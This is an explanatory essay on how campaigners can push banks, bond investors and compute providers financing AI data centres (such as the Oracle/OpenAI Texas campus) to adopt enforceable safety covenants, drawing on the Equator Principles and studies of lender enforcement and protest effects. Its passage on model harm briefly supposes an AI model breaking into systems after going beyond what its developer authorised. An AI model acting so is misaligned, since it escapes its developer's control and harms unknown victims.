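# How civil-society pressure puts binding safety conditions on AI's lenders and compute providers

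## Who finances and supplies the computing behind AI

Civil-society groups sometimes get banks and infrastructure companies to attach safety conditions to the projects they finance or host. In the 1980s, campaigners pressed the World Bank to do this for dams and roads. They later pressed private banks, and more recently the companies that pay for and run the computing behind artificial intelligence.

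Civil society means organisations outside government and business, such as campaign groups, residents' associations, unions and charities, along with the journalists and researchers whose findings they use. These groups usually want a safeguard, which is a requirement meant to prevent or repair harm from a particular activity. A safeguard is a binding condition only if someone can enforce it and a breach has a stated consequence.

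AI is open to this kind of pressure because few AI developers own the machines they use. Most rent them from a compute provider, such as a large cloud company or a specialist AI cloud, which supplies computing capacity for training or running AI. The provider often rents its building from another company, which has usually borrowed most of the building's cost. The provider, the building's owner and the lenders could therefore each, in principle, set safety conditions before agreeing to rent or lend.

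### One data centre from end to end

Bloomberg Law's *Banks Ready $38 Billion of Debt for Oracle-Tied Data Centers* (September 2025) reported that JPMorgan Chase and the Japanese bank MUFG were leading a loan package of roughly $38 billion for two data-centre campuses. Techstrong IT reported that $23.25 billion was for a site in Texas and $14.75 billion for one in Wisconsin, and that the other lenders included Wells Fargo, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs, Sumitomo Mitsui and Société Générale.

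OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gets computing from Oracle, a database company that has become a compute provider, under a $300 billion contract. Oracle rents the buildings and sublets them to OpenAI, according to *Oracle’s Deluge of AI Debt Pushes Wall Street to the Limit*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Vantage Data Centers is developing two campuses under this arrangement. Its Texas campus, "Frontier", is to have ten data centres on 1,200 acres and cost $25 billion, according to FStech's *JPMorgan and MUFG to lead $22bn financing for Vantage Data Centers*. The investment firms Silver Lake and DigitalBridge committed $3 billion of that in equity, according to Capital Brief's *JP Morgan and MUFG to lead US$22b data centre financing deal*. Lenders were to supply nearly all the rest.

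This is project finance, in which lenders fund a company created for one project and are repaid from that project's income. Oracle pays rent to the project company, which uses it to pay the banks, and the debt stays off Oracle's balance sheet. The stock-market site Parameter described both loans as senior secured, which means the lenders have first claim on the project's assets if it fails. It put the term at four years, with options to extend for two more, and said the borrower pays only interest until the buildings start operating.

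Some deals also have a guarantor, which promises to pay if the tenant cannot. Press reports on the $38 billion package mention none, so the lenders are relying on Oracle's rent, and Oracle is relying on OpenAI, which loses money, for much of its future revenue. In other deals, a richer company backs the project. *Bankernas AI-larm* (Colliander, 2026) describes a Google-backed campus in Hubbard, Texas, which Nexus Data Centers is building and the AI developer Anthropic is leasing, with $15 billion of debt from banks led by Morgan Stanley. The chipmaker Nvidia has kept an option to back as much as $125 billion of other companies' AI financing, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debt Has Exploded 4X To Nearly $500 Billion* (2026). A guarantor can ask for a lot in return, since the lenders may not lend without its guarantee.

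Each party in the chain can propose conditions to the next. The banks have a loan agreement with the project company, the project company has a lease with Oracle, and Oracle has a computing contract with OpenAI. A bank that wanted quieter cooling fans could ask its borrower directly. To influence how OpenAI tests its models, the bank would also need conditions written into the lease and the computing contract, whose parties have little reason to include them.

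### How the banks passed on the risk

Banks that lead a loan of this size promise the whole sum, planning to sell shares of it to other lenders, a process called syndication. Syndication of the Oracle loans went slowly because most banks and institutional investors limit their exposure to any one company, and by late 2025 many of the likely buyers were reaching their limits on Oracle.

JPMorgan and MUFG spent months trying to spread the loans among other lenders, and some banks reportedly tried to sell at a discount to buyers outside banking, according to The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*, which drew on the Financial Times. Banks were also considering significant risk transfers, in which the loan stays on the bank's books but credit funds, insurers or other investors take on part of the possible loss in exchange for a return. Vantage, however, said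 that more than 50 lenders had joined and that every lead bank had sold down its share. Lenders relaxed somewhat after Oracle said it would issue roughly $50 billion in stock and bonds to cover its 2026 needs.

The unease returned in the autumn of 2026, over other Oracle sites. In September banks were quoting $18 billion of loans for a New Mexico campus at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to CNA's *Oracle's $18 billion data center debt under pressure, FT reports*. S&P had by then cut Oracle's credit rating to one notch above junk. In early November Ehsan (2026) reported in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* that an unnamed seller was offering about a dozen data-centre loans. One related to a site where Oracle had given notice of force majeure, a claim that events outside its control excuse it from a contractual duty. Later that month the Chinese-language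 星島日報 reported in *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026) that ING and Société Générale were seeking to sell up to $800 million of data-centre debt, partly because they worried about tighter regulation after the US midterm elections.

Lenders can influence who occupies a data centre. They balked at financing an expansion in Abilene, Texas, with Oracle as the tenant, so the developer, Crusoe, leased it to Microsoft instead. But they were concerned about Oracle's credit, not safety, and their reluctance did not prevent the expansion from being leased.

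A developer can get around reluctant banks by borrowing from bond investors instead. Some large banks that had funded other Oracle deals did not fund a campus in Michigan, and its developer, Related Digital, decided to issue bonds, with the money manager Pimco set to buy a large share. Substitution occurs when one lender or provider refuses or sets conditions and another steps in without them. The Michigan banks were worried about concentration, not safeguards, but a developer could take the same route to avoid a safeguard it didn't want.

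Loan sales also make lenders harder to target. A campaign against JPMorgan over the Texas site might find that dozens of little-known institutions now own most of the loan. Conditions already in the loan agreement normally survive a sale, because the buyer takes the loan on its existing terms. But a bank that expects to sell a loan within six months has less reason to check on the borrower, a problem economists know well from mortgage lending before 2008.

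### Who could set a condition, and when

Lenders in project finance have the most leverage before they sign, when the project cannot go ahead without them. They still have leverage as they pay out the loan, because they can make payment depend on a condition precedent, something the borrower must show first, such as a permit. After that they rely on covenants, the promises a borrower must keep while the loan is outstanding. Private banks also have a shared code on environmental and social risk in project finance, the Equator Principles of 2003.

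A corporate loan goes to a whole company, which can spend it as it likes within the terms. The bank can therefore ask for promises about the company's conduct anywhere, which looks useful if the concern is an AI model rather than a building. It can ask when it first lends and again when the loan comes up for renewal. Renewal can matter a good deal for a company with large debts falling due. CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company, owed about $35.6 billion by mid-2026, with some $15 billion due through 2028, Asianet Newsable reported. Unless it can repay that from its own cash, it will have to seek new financing. A company with credit as strong as Microsoft's, however, can try another bank if it dislikes the conditions.

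Bonds are debt that a company sells to many investors at once. The company and the banks arranging the sale write the terms, and investors usually can only accept them or not buy, so any condition has to be included before the sale. A very large buyer such as Pimco may be able to negotiate, but most cannot. Some cannot even refuse to buy. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Hyperscaler bonds* (2026) explains that funds tracking a bond index have to buy what the index contains, and that a company's weight in the index can increase as it borrows more. ("Hyperscalers" are the largest cloud companies.) Bonds are a large part of the financing. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had sold over $370.7 billion of them by 4 November 2026, about a fifth of all US investment-grade issuance in the year, according to figures in The Standard's *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high*.

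Private credit means loans made by investment funds and insurers instead of banks. A few lenders negotiate directly with the borrower, so they could set almost any condition before signing. Outsiders seldom see the terms. The sums have become very large. *AI's real bottleneck is no longer chips. It's capital and consent* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan by Nvidia and six investment firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and KKR, for financing vehicles worth more than $500 billion.

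Equity investors own part of the company they fund. An investor in a project company, as Silver Lake is in Texas, can set conditions before investing and use its votes or board seats afterwards. Shareholders in a listed company can vote at its annual meeting, though in the United States most resolutions they propose are advisory. Companies turn to equity when debt gets expensive. In October 2026 Meta planned to raise $95 billion through share sales, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, SpaceX Detail New Financing Plans as Capital Squeeze Hits AI Industry* (2026).

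Lenders have no leverage over AI spending that companies fund themselves. The Dallas Fed noted in February 2026 that the large cloud companies appeared to have paid for much of the early build-out, some $500 billion to $600 billion since 2023, from their own profits. But lenders are gaining leverage because planned spending now exceeds those profits. Morgan Stanley's analysts expected the big technology companies to generate only about half of the $3 trillion they were set to spend through 2028. Lenders are gaining leverage fastest over weaker borrowers. Elon Musk claimed that debt markets had almost entirely closed to firms without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. His company SpaceX rents out computing, so he has an interest in saying so, but Morgan Stanley's analysts also saw a widening gap between borrowers, with Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft in the stronger position.

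### How much debt there is, and where it sits

The best current figures come from the US Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report of November 2026. According to Lichtenberg's (2026) summary, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, about five times the total for all of 2023. This debt made up about 31% of the year's investment-grade issuance by non-financial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023.

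Other counts are lower, mostly because they define the debt differently. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) compared the Fed's figure with a market estimate of $599 billion and explained that the Fed leaves out one class of private placements, debt that a borrower sells directly to a few investors. The true total is therefore probably higher than $680 billion, and the omitted debt is the hardest for outsiders to see.

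Much of the commitment never appears as debt in the technology companies' accounts. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a paper by officials at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, describes the usual arrangement. A group of sponsors sets up and puts equity into a separate company, which borrows from private credit funds and other institutions to build or buy the data centre. The cloud company typically takes a minority stake, signs a long lease or promises to buy the capacity, and may add guarantees. Its payments service the debt. The paper, which gives the officials' own views and not the bank's, calls this "shadow borrowing", which is economically close to debt but mostly sits outside the cloud company's balance sheet. Banks also give these separate companies lines of funding.

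The Fed estimated the size of such promises at seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. It found more than $1 trillion in leases that had not yet begun, and more than $2 trillion in guarantees and contracts that oblige the companies to pay whether or not they use the capacity. These are maximum amounts, not discounted for the years until payment, so adding them to the companies' debt would be wrong. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt vehicles hold the riskier portions of data-centre developers' debt. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure, on a broad definition that includes loans to technology firms and electricity utilities.

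Michael Barr, a Fed governor, was thinking of investors when he complained that in a sell-off "it is hard to know where risk resides". Campaigners have the same difficulty, because they first have to find out who the lender is.

### What civil society can do about it

The most familiar means is a public campaign that pressures a named company through letters, protests, boycotts or appeals to its customers. Campaigns can also press governments for rules that bind every lender at once. In *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks*, for example, the AI Now Institute asks US federal policymakers to keep pension funds out of speculative securities linked to data centres, if necessary by making them sell. This would protect savers from losses and might make money scarcer for the riskiest projects, but it would not by itself make a data centre or a model safer.

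Investigative reporting often has to come before other forms of pressure. Much of what the public knows about the $38 billion package, including the names of the banks, comes from anonymous sources quoted by reporters. Workers at a bank or compute provider may know about contracts that no reporter has found, and they can petition, refuse tasks or resign publicly.

People can file a formal complaint with a body that has a duty to hear it, such as a regulator or a development bank's complaints office, or they can sue in a court, which can order a company to stop. Either way they need standing, the recognised right to bring the case, which they usually get by showing that the harm affects them. Even a case that fails may hurt a project-financed data centre, because interest accrues while construction is delayed and no rent comes in.

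Shareholder resolutions are proposals that investors put to a vote at a company's annual meeting. Investors can file them at Oracle, Microsoft or JPMorgan, which have public shareholders, but not at Vantage, which has none.

### Site harm, use harm and model harm

Which of these means can work depends heavily on the kind of harm. Site harm affects people who live near a data centre, through noise, polluted air, power lines or higher electricity bills, and those people can vote and hire lawyers. According to Stan, the number of local bans on data centres in the United States passed 500 in July 2026. The Decoder reported that Maine's legislature voted for a moratorium on data centres of 20 megawatts or more, but the governor vetoed it in April because it would have blocked a $550 million project at a former paper mill. Such fights also matter to lenders, because a project that never opens earns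 no rent.

Use harm comes from what a customer does with the computing. Suppose an intelligence agency rents cloud storage for the intercepted phone calls of an entire population. Those people may live thousands of miles from the servers, and the data centre's neighbours may notice nothing. The compute provider is the company best placed to act, because it has a contract with the agency and can cut off the service. The bank that financed the building may not know that the agency is a customer.

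Model harm comes from an AI model's capabilities or behaviour. For example, a model could find flaws in widely used software and break into computer systems, either because a criminal asked it to or because it went beyond what its developer had authorised. The victims could be anywhere, and nobody can identify them in advance, which makes legal standing hard to establish. In the Texas chain, OpenAI, the subtenant, knows the most about this danger, and Oracle and the project company are between it and the banks.

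## What makes a safety condition binding

Suppose a lender persuades the company building the Texas campus to promise quieter cooling fans. Whether the neighbours ever get them depends on details that companies rarely put in press releases. Five questions bring those details out:

- Who owes the duty, and to whom? A bank can enforce a promise made to it. Possibly nobody can enforce a promise made to "the community".
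- What counts as a breach? A company can hardly break a promise to "limit noise", but it can break a promise to stay under 55 decibels at the property line.
- Who checks?
- What follows a breach?
- Who may waive the condition, meaning excuse a breach or drop the requirement? Often it is not the person whom the condition protects.

A condition isn't binding if nobody can enforce it or if breaking it has no stated consequence. A condition with vague wording, a lack of inspectors or easy waivers is still binding, but these flaws can make it nearly worthless.

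### From pledges to statutes

Safety conditions come in eight common forms, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Form | Who owes it to whom | What counts as a breach | Who checks | What follows | Who may waive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Company to the public at large | Conduct that contradicts the pledge | Press, campaigners | Bad publicity | The company |
| Voluntary code | Member to fellow members, at most | Falling short of the code | Mostly the member | At most, loss of membership | Mostly the member |
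| Internal exclusion list | Staff to management | Backing a listed activity | Compliance staff | A rejected deal | Management |
| Terms of service | Customer to provider | A forbidden use | Provider, if anyone | Suspension or termination | Provider |
| Condition precedent | Borrower to lenders | A missing document or step | Lenders, consultants | No payment | Lenders |
| Covenant | Borrower to lenders | A broken promise | Borrower, consultants | Time to fix it, then default | Lenders |
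| Regulatory undertaking | Company to a public authority | Departure from the agreed terms | The authority | Court action or a penalty | The authority |
| Statute | Everyone it covers, to the state | Conduct the law forbids | Regulators, police | Fines, court orders | Only the legislature, though regulators can hold back |

Pledges, codes and exclusion lists (lists of what a bank won't finance) are not binding, because the company can change or drop them without anyone's permission. They can still affect lending, since a loan officer whose bank has ruled out coal mines won't spend much time on a proposal for one. Terms of service, such as Microsoft's for its cloud, are part of a contract. A regulatory undertaking is a promise to a public authority, like those OpenAI has given to state attorneys general, and the authority can usually go to court to enforce it.

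The order is only approximate. In one way a condition precedent is stronger than a covenant, because the lender enforces it by simply withholding the money until the borrower produces the permit. A covenant still applies after the lender has paid out the whole loan, but the lender has to decide to act on it. A strict covenant with an attentive lender may also achieve more than a statute that no agency has the staff to enforce.

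### One loan condition, step by step

The private banks' shared code, the Equator Principles (2020), sets out a full procedure for turning a worry about a project into a contract term. The Equator Principles' *Guidance for EPFIs on Incorporating Environmental and Social Considerations into Loan Documentation* (2014) gives member banks ("EPFIs") sample clauses. A data-centre campus that will run on its own gas turbines, for example, could raise such a worry because the exhaust could harm people living nearby.

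Before the bank lends, the borrower has to satisfy it that it has properly assessed the harm the project could do. If the bank puts the project in Category A, for significant harm that could be diverse, irreversible or unprecedented, an independent consultant reviews the assessment. If the consultant finds that exhaust from the project's turbines would exceed the applicable limits, the bank and the borrower agree on an action plan that lists the gaps and how the borrower will close them, for example by fitting pollution controls to every turbine within a year.

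Under Principle 8 of the Equator Principles, borrowers on Category A projects and milder Category B projects promise in the loan documents to follow the plan "in all material respects" during construction and operation, and to report on their compliance at least once a year. Borrowers in every category also promise to obey local environmental and social law.

The borrower then asks for its first payment. The sample conditions precedent in the Equator Principles guidance include certified copies of the permits, the impact assessment, and a consultant's report confirming that the borrower's environmental plan for construction is working.

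During construction, the borrower's staff or outside experts write monitoring reports, and on a Category A project independent experts write or verify them. Suppose the report after a year shows that half the turbines still have no controls. Some loan agreements attach conditions to every payment to the borrower, which the guidance suggests considering for sensitive projects. Under these agreements, the borrower must show the agent, the bank that acts for all the lenders, which planned actions it has completed. If the agent isn't satisfied, the lenders can withhold the money. This affects the borrower quickly because contractors expect regular payment.

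Under Principle 8, the bank first works with the borrower to fix the problem within an agreed grace period. If that fails, the bank may use its remedies, "including calling an event of default, as considered appropriate". An event of default entitles the lenders to cancel the rest of the loan, demand immediate repayment of what they have lent, and seize the assets that secure it. The 2014 guidance had the same passage without the reference to default. The banks had made the threat more explicit by 2020, but they still decide whether to use it. Lenders seldom want to, because they could end up owning an unfinished data centre with polluting turbines.

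Lenders get another chance to enforce their conditions when construction finishes. In project finance, the companies behind a project often remain liable for its debt until the project passes a completion test. The guidance has a sample clause that makes environmental compliance part of the test, which gives those companies their own reason to get the turbines fixed.

### How a voluntary code becomes a contract term

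Banks adopt the Equator Principles voluntarily, and under its disclaimer the code creates no rights or liabilities. Ignoring Principle 8 would not in itself give anyone grounds to sue a bank. But once a borrower signs a loan agreement containing the covenant, contract law binds the borrower to it, even though the wording came from a voluntary code.

Lenders can also write the code itself into the loan. Law Insider's *Equator Principles*, a page in a database of contract clauses, includes clauses from two agreements of the gas exporter Venture Global in which the borrowers state that they comply with the code in all material respects. The statement covers only one closing date, so it is weaker than a promise to keep complying, but a false statement to a lender is normally a ground for default. A legal commentary in Business Law Today also noted that failing to comply with the 2020 version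 could be an event of default.

These pieces appear together in NextDecade's *Credit Agreement* (2025), a loan for a gas liquefaction plant in Texas. MUFG, one of the two lead banks on the Texas data centre, is the lenders' agent. The agreement has sections on conditions precedent, obeying government rules, and environmental and social reporting. "Project Environmental Default" is one of its 18 kinds of default.

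### What outsiders can see and do

Outsiders can read that agreement because US securities rules require listed companies such as NextDecade to file their important contracts. Vantage isn't listed, so its loan agreements normally stay private. Some AI borrowers do file theirs, including CoreWeave, whose *Term Loan Credit Agreement* includes a form for certifying compliance. But filed documents can be incomplete. BamSEC, a database of company filings, lists a "limited waiver" of one CoreWeave loan agreement, and CoreWeave omitted passages from the waiver that it considered commercially sensitive.

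The banks' own reports contain little information about how covenants are enforced. Members of the Equator Principles must publish how many deals they closed each year, by risk category, sector and region, but not how many borrowers broke covenants or how many breaches the bank waived. They name a project only if the client agrees. Standard Chartered's *Equator Principles Reporting 2025* counts 70 project-finance deals, 13 of them in Category A, and has no figures on breaches or waivers. An independent reviewer also checks a sample of each full member's deals at least every three years, according to the Equator Principles website, but the bank only has to publish a summary.

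An outsider who gets hold of a loan agreement still usually can't enforce it. Generally, only the parties to a contract can sue to enforce it, unless they meant to give an outsider that right, which lenders rarely do. The people living near the turbines therefore have no contract claim against the borrower for breaking its promise, or against the bank for overlooking the breach. They may have a claim under environmental law, but it doesn't depend on the loan.

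Persuading one bank may not be enough either. In the standard project-loan documents described in Infrastructure Asia's *Common Terms Agreement*, lenders vote on common actions and limit what each may do alone, so a campaign that persuades one bank out of fifty gains only that bank's vote.

Outsiders can, however, give the lenders a reason to act. One sample event of default in the Equator Principles guidance is an environmental or social claim against the borrower that could reasonably be expected to have a serious effect on the project. A strong lawsuit by the neighbours could put the loan in default before they win. Another sample clause requires the borrower to respond to protests. The Principles also require borrowers on Category A projects, and some on Category B projects, to set up a complaints process for affected people. The monitoring consultant can then use the neighbours' complaints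 as evidence.

### The promise to obey the law

A general promise to obey the law may be the easiest way for a new safety rule to enter a loan. In the NextDecade agreement, any reference to a government rule includes later amendments to it and regulations made under it. A promise to obey all applicable law goes further, because it also covers new statutes. If Texas set noise limits for data centres next year, a borrower that had made such a promise would owe compliance to its lenders as well as to the state, without renegotiating the loan. The state could still fine the borrower for a violation even if the lenders waived their own remedies.

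But the promise covers only laws that apply to the borrower. A statute on testing AI models would bind OpenAI but not the company that owns the Texas buildings. By itself, it would give that company's banks no new rights, though a bank that lent directly to OpenAI would gain some.

It also helps if regulators enforce the law. Jiang, an accounting researcher at the National University of Singapore, and three colleagues studied US loans with environmental covenants. Borrowers with these covenants cut their toxic releases more in states where regulators inspected and penalised factories more often. One likely reason is that lenders learn of violations from the regulator. An AI safety statute without inspectors would give lenders much less information about violations.

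### Terms nobody checks, and covenants the lender always waives

Some cloud providers forbid harmful uses in their terms of service but never check what customers are doing, perhaps because they have promised not to look at customers' data. Such a term is binding because the provider can cut off a customer who breaches it, but it has no effect until someone else, such as a journalist or an employee, discovers the breach. If nobody could ever discover a breach, the term would be unenforceable and effectively just a pledge.

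A covenant that the lender always waives is still legally binding, but its practical effect depends on how the lender responds to breaches. The lender keeps the right to enforce it, and loan agreements often have a "no waiver" clause, which normally means that overlooking one breach doesn't give up the right to act on the next. If the lender charges a fee or a higher interest rate for each waiver, the borrower has some reason to comply. But a borrower that has repeatedly had free waivers will reasonably expect another.

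### How often lenders enforce

Nobody appears to have published a figure for how often lenders enforce or waive environmental covenants in project finance. The closest evidence comes from ordinary corporate loans in the United States, and most of it is indirect.

Environmental covenants are common. Lui (2021), in *Essays on Accounting and Environmental Covenants in US Private Lending Agreements*, found that about 57% of loan agreements named at least one federal environmental law the borrower had to obey. Jiang and colleagues looked for more specific duties to disclose, prevent, clean up or audit pollution, and found at least one in 42% of loans. In about half of those, the borrower had only a duty to disclose, so a chemical spill would breach that duty only if the borrower failed to tell the bank.

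Companies don't announce that they have breached an environmental covenant, so Lui counted a breach whenever a company broke a federal environmental law while it had a loan with such a covenant. On this measure, borrowers breached about 11% of the covenants each year between 1996 and 2016. Lenders didn't seem to punish borrowers for this. The borrower's next loan typically had no higher interest rate and no more financial covenants, and it tended to list fewer environmental laws than before.

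Yet these borrowers' capital spending rose over the following one to two years, while spending didn't change at companies that broke environmental law without such a covenant. Lui suggests that lenders were pressing borrowers to invest in compliance. That is plausible, because a bank can put pressure on a borrower without changing the terms of the next contract. But lenders ask for these covenants more often from risky borrowers and those that put up collateral, and such companies may differ in other ways too.

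Financial covenants set limits such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings, and researchers can work out from a company's accounts when it has crossed one. *Lender Forbearance* (Bird, Ertan and colleagues, 2022) compared borrowers just on either side of the limit, using loans from 1996 to 2008, and directly estimated that lenders enforced about 11% of breaches. (Lui's 11% is a rate of breach, and the match is a coincidence.) The lead bank can waive a breach, miss it, or fail to tell the other lenders about it. If it tells them, they vote. Enforcement was about four percentage points less likely under more restrictive voting rules, and it was also less likely when the borrower could easily get money elsewhere.

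If environmental covenants work the same way, lenders are unlikely to enforce them strictly on a data-centre loan with fifty lenders and a borrower who has other offers. Market conditions can change that. The enforcement rate that Bird and colleagues estimated ranged from 5% to 18% over the period and was highest when credit was tightest. Banks trying to get out of Oracle-linked loans in late 2026 might care more about a missed environmental deadline than they did a year earlier.

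*The Economic Consequences of Firms' Commitment to ESG Practices*, by Amiram, Gavious and colleagues, examines US corporate loans made between 2001 and 2007, when Citi, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan adopted the Equator Principles. After a bank joined, its loans had more and longer environmental covenants than those of comparable lenders. Its loans with such covenants also became more likely to end early or be renegotiated, which the paper interprets as a sign of active enforcement.

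Renegotiations and early loan endings may show banks responding to breaches of environmental covenants, but Amiram and colleagues did not observe the breaches or what the banks did about them. Borrowers also renegotiate to get better terms, and they end loans early when they find cheaper ones. Some of the renegotiations could have loosened the environmental covenants. Amiram and colleagues also found that borrowers' emissions scores were about 8 points higher, on a scale of 100, in the year after the loan. That is harder to explain by cheap refinancing, though banks that had just adopted an environmental code may also have started choosing cleaner borrowers.

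## Why a lender or provider gives in to public pressure

A bank that insists on pollution controls may lose the borrower to a bank that doesn't. The campaigners asking for those controls have no contract with the bank and usually own little or none of its stock. Banks have sometimes given in anyway, and researchers have offered four main explanations.

### Four explanations

In 1998, the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described one way a local group can act when its own government won't listen. The group finds allies abroad, who press someone with power over that government or over the project. They called this a "boomerang" because the complaint leaves the country and comes back as outside pressure. For example, villagers who can't stop a data centre at home might ask a French campaign group to press the French bank financing it.

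Baron and Diermeier (2007), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, model a campaign as a demand, a reward if the target meets it, and a threat of harm if the target refuses. The target compares the cost of meeting the demand with the threatened harm. It can also fight the campaign, or build a good reputation beforehand so that activists choose a different target.

Governments own and fund public lenders such as the World Bank. Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney, also political scientists, argue that managers at these lenders therefore change course when the governments in control insist on it. Campaigners then have to persuade those governments, and this was a large part of the World Bank campaigns.

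Susan Park, a scholar of international relations, argues that activists change what a lender's staff think is proper. After years of arguing with environmentalists, a loan officer may come to see an impact assessment as an ordinary part of good lending, even if nobody threatens her.

The boomerang account mostly explains how pressure reaches a lender and leaves open why the lender yields, so it is compatible with any of the other three accounts, which make different predictions. A bank that is weighing costs should give in sooner when its customers can easily leave, and should drop the safeguard once the threat has passed. A bank whose staff believe in the safeguard should keep it. If government control determines whether lenders yield, private lenders, which supply most of the debt behind AI, should rarely change. Mazet-Sonilhac's *Banks Under Pressure* links the recent departure of large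 US banks from a climate alliance to pressure from Republican lawmakers. That departure looks more like cost-weighing than conviction.

### When giving in is worth the cost

The cost-weighing account reduces to a simple rule. A target accepts a demand if

C < q × r × L

Here C is the target's cost of accepting, including any lost business. L is the loss the campaign could cause, q is the probability that it causes that loss, and r is the share of the expected loss that accepting would remove.

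Suppose campaigners ask a bank to make pollution controls a condition of a data-centre loan. The figures in this example are invented. Accepting would cost the bank $20 million in lost fees and extra work. The campaign has a 10% chance of costing it $300 million, an expected loss of $30 million. If accepting would cut that expected loss by 80%, the bank accepts, because the $24 million reduction exceeds the $20 million cost. If accepting would cut it only by half, the bank refuses, because the reduction is just $15 million.

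The threat is the same size in both cases, but in the second the bank refuses because it doubts that the campaigners will leave it alone if it gives in. That doubt may be justified. During the campaign against the Dakota Access oil pipeline in the northern United States, petitions first targeted the banks lending to the project, and later ones added banks that lent to the companies behind it. A bank that had dropped its project loan could still have been targeted for lending to one of those companies.

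Campaigners can reduce this doubt by publicly crediting companies that comply. In March 2018 the French group Les Amis de la Terre called for a boycott of Société Générale over NextDecade's Rio Grande gas terminal in Texas. On the same web page, the group wrote more favorably of BNP Paribas, which had promised to stop financing unconventional fossil fuels.

A bank also has cheaper options than a binding condition. Suppose publishing a pledge to "support cleaner data centres" would cost $5 million and satisfy enough people to remove 60% of the expected loss. The pledge would leave the bank $13 million better off than refusing, while the binding condition, even at r = 0.8, would leave it only $4 million better off, so the bank will choose the pledge. With these figures, the campaigners get their condition only if the pledge would remove less than 30% of the expected loss, so they have to keep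 campaigning after the bank announces the pledge and explain why it isn't enough.

In practice, banks seem able to respond to public pressure without adding conditions to their loans. Protesters picketed branches of U.S. Bank over the Dakota Access pipeline and hung banners in the stadium that carries the bank's name. The bank said it would stop financing pipelines but was soon financing new ones, according to *Depositors Disciplining Banks* (Homanen, 2018). ING, DNB and BNP Paribas sold their shares of the pipeline loan. A bank that sells is no longer a target of the petition, but the sale puts no new duty on the borrower, and the bank loses its vote on how the lenders enforce existing duties.

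The rule is crude because it treats each campaign as a single event, although giving in once may attract the next group. *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism* (Baron, 2016) points out that activists expect to gain more from campaigns against "soft", or vulnerable, firms. It therefore costs a soft firm more to keep activists away by improving its conduct in advance, and some soft firms risk a campaign instead.

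The other explanations also fit the rule. If Park is right, a bank's staff may see little cost in a condition they already think normal, so C is small. A government that controls a lender can make L very large by threatening its funding. C also falls if rival banks adopt the same condition, because the borrower can no longer avoid it by switching banks, which is one attraction of a shared code.

### Protests and share prices

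A listed company might fear a campaign because investors could sell its shares. The best-known evidence comes from a study of 342 protests against listed US companies that the New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990. The study compares each company's share price, from 20 days before the protest to five days after, with the price predicted from how its shares usually move with the market.

On average, the shares did about 1% worse than predicted. But some of the protests coincided with other company news, such as layoffs, lawsuits or earnings announcements. Excluding those protests reduces the average shortfall to 0.4%.

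Other things being equal, returns were about 4 percentage points lower when the protest concerned workers and about 5.6 points lower when it concerned consumers. Environmental protests had no detectable extra effect. Surprisingly, neither did the size of the crowd or an accompanying boycott. Each extra paragraph of coverage in the Times went with a further drop of about a tenth of a point. Companies that had been in the news a lot in the previous year lost less, perhaps because investors already knew about their problems.

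If that still holds, investors would learn little from a protest outside Microsoft or Oracle, since the press writes about both constantly. But the data are old, and few of the protests were about lending. The data also include only protests that a national newspaper reported, so the average effect of all protests is probably smaller. And the measurement stops after five days, so it would miss any later recovery in the share price.

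A lower share price also costs the company money only indirectly, since the shareholders bear the loss. These figures don't show whether a company signed an enforceable agreement the next week or ignored the protesters.

### Deposits at banks that financed a pipeline

Banks have a more direct reason to worry about the public, because they lend out money that the public can withdraw. Homanen (2019), in *Active Depositors*, tested whether people withdrew their money over the Dakota Access pipeline. Seventeen banks lent to the pipeline, and nine of them had many US branches. US banks report each branch's deposits every June, so Homanen could compare deposits at those nine banks' branches with deposits at other banks' branches, before the campaign and in the year to June 2017.

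Deposits at the pipeline lenders grew 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points more slowly than they otherwise would have. Growth averaged 8.3% a year, so most of these banks were still gaining deposits. Homanen estimated the total shortfall at $16.5 billion to $22 billion. If every missing dollar had gone to a comparison bank, the method would count it twice, and the true shortfall would be half as large, $8.25 billion to $11 billion.

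Several details suggest that depositors were acting on their values. The effect was larger in states where more people searched online for how to donate to the protesters, in counties where at least 70% of people believed the climate was warming, and in the states the pipeline crosses. If depositors had been afraid for their money, those with balances above the insured limit would have left first, but their deposits barely moved.

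There are three reasons to doubt the size of the effect. First, campaigners had counted $55 million in withdrawals from closed accounts by February 2017, and even Homanen's lowest estimate is 150 times that. Many people may have moved money without telling anyone, or opened their next account elsewhere, but that would have to explain a very large gap. Second, the pipeline lenders were mostly large commercial banks, which may have had a poor year for other reasons. Wells Fargo did, having opened millions of accounts without its customers' permission, though the result holds without it. Third, the tests treat the 10,902 affected branches as largely separate pieces of evidence. A scandal affects all of a bank's branches at once, so there were really only nine cases, and the estimate is less certain than it looks.

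When depositors leave, a bank loses much less in profit than in deposits. Suppose each dollar of deposits saves a bank two cents a year compared with borrowing it elsewhere, an invented but plausible figure. Losing $8.25 billion would then cost the nine banks about $165 million a year, or roughly $18 million each. That is enough to matter to whoever runs the branches, but perhaps too little to make a large bank give up an important client.

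### Ten years of campaigns in France

The Dakota Access study depends on one episode, while *Some Don't Like it Hot* (Mazet-Sonilhac and Mésonnier, 2024) draws on 244 occasions between 2010 and 2020 when a campaign group publicly criticised a French bank brand over climate change. The records came from a consultancy that tracks such groups. The two economists, from Bocconi University and the Banque de France, scored each criticism by how harsh it was, how prominently it named the bank and how much reach the group had. They combined the scores into a monthly index of each bank's "brown" reputation, assuming that the public forgets half of what it has heard after six months. They then compared the index with household deposits at 100 banks in each of mainland France's 94 départements.

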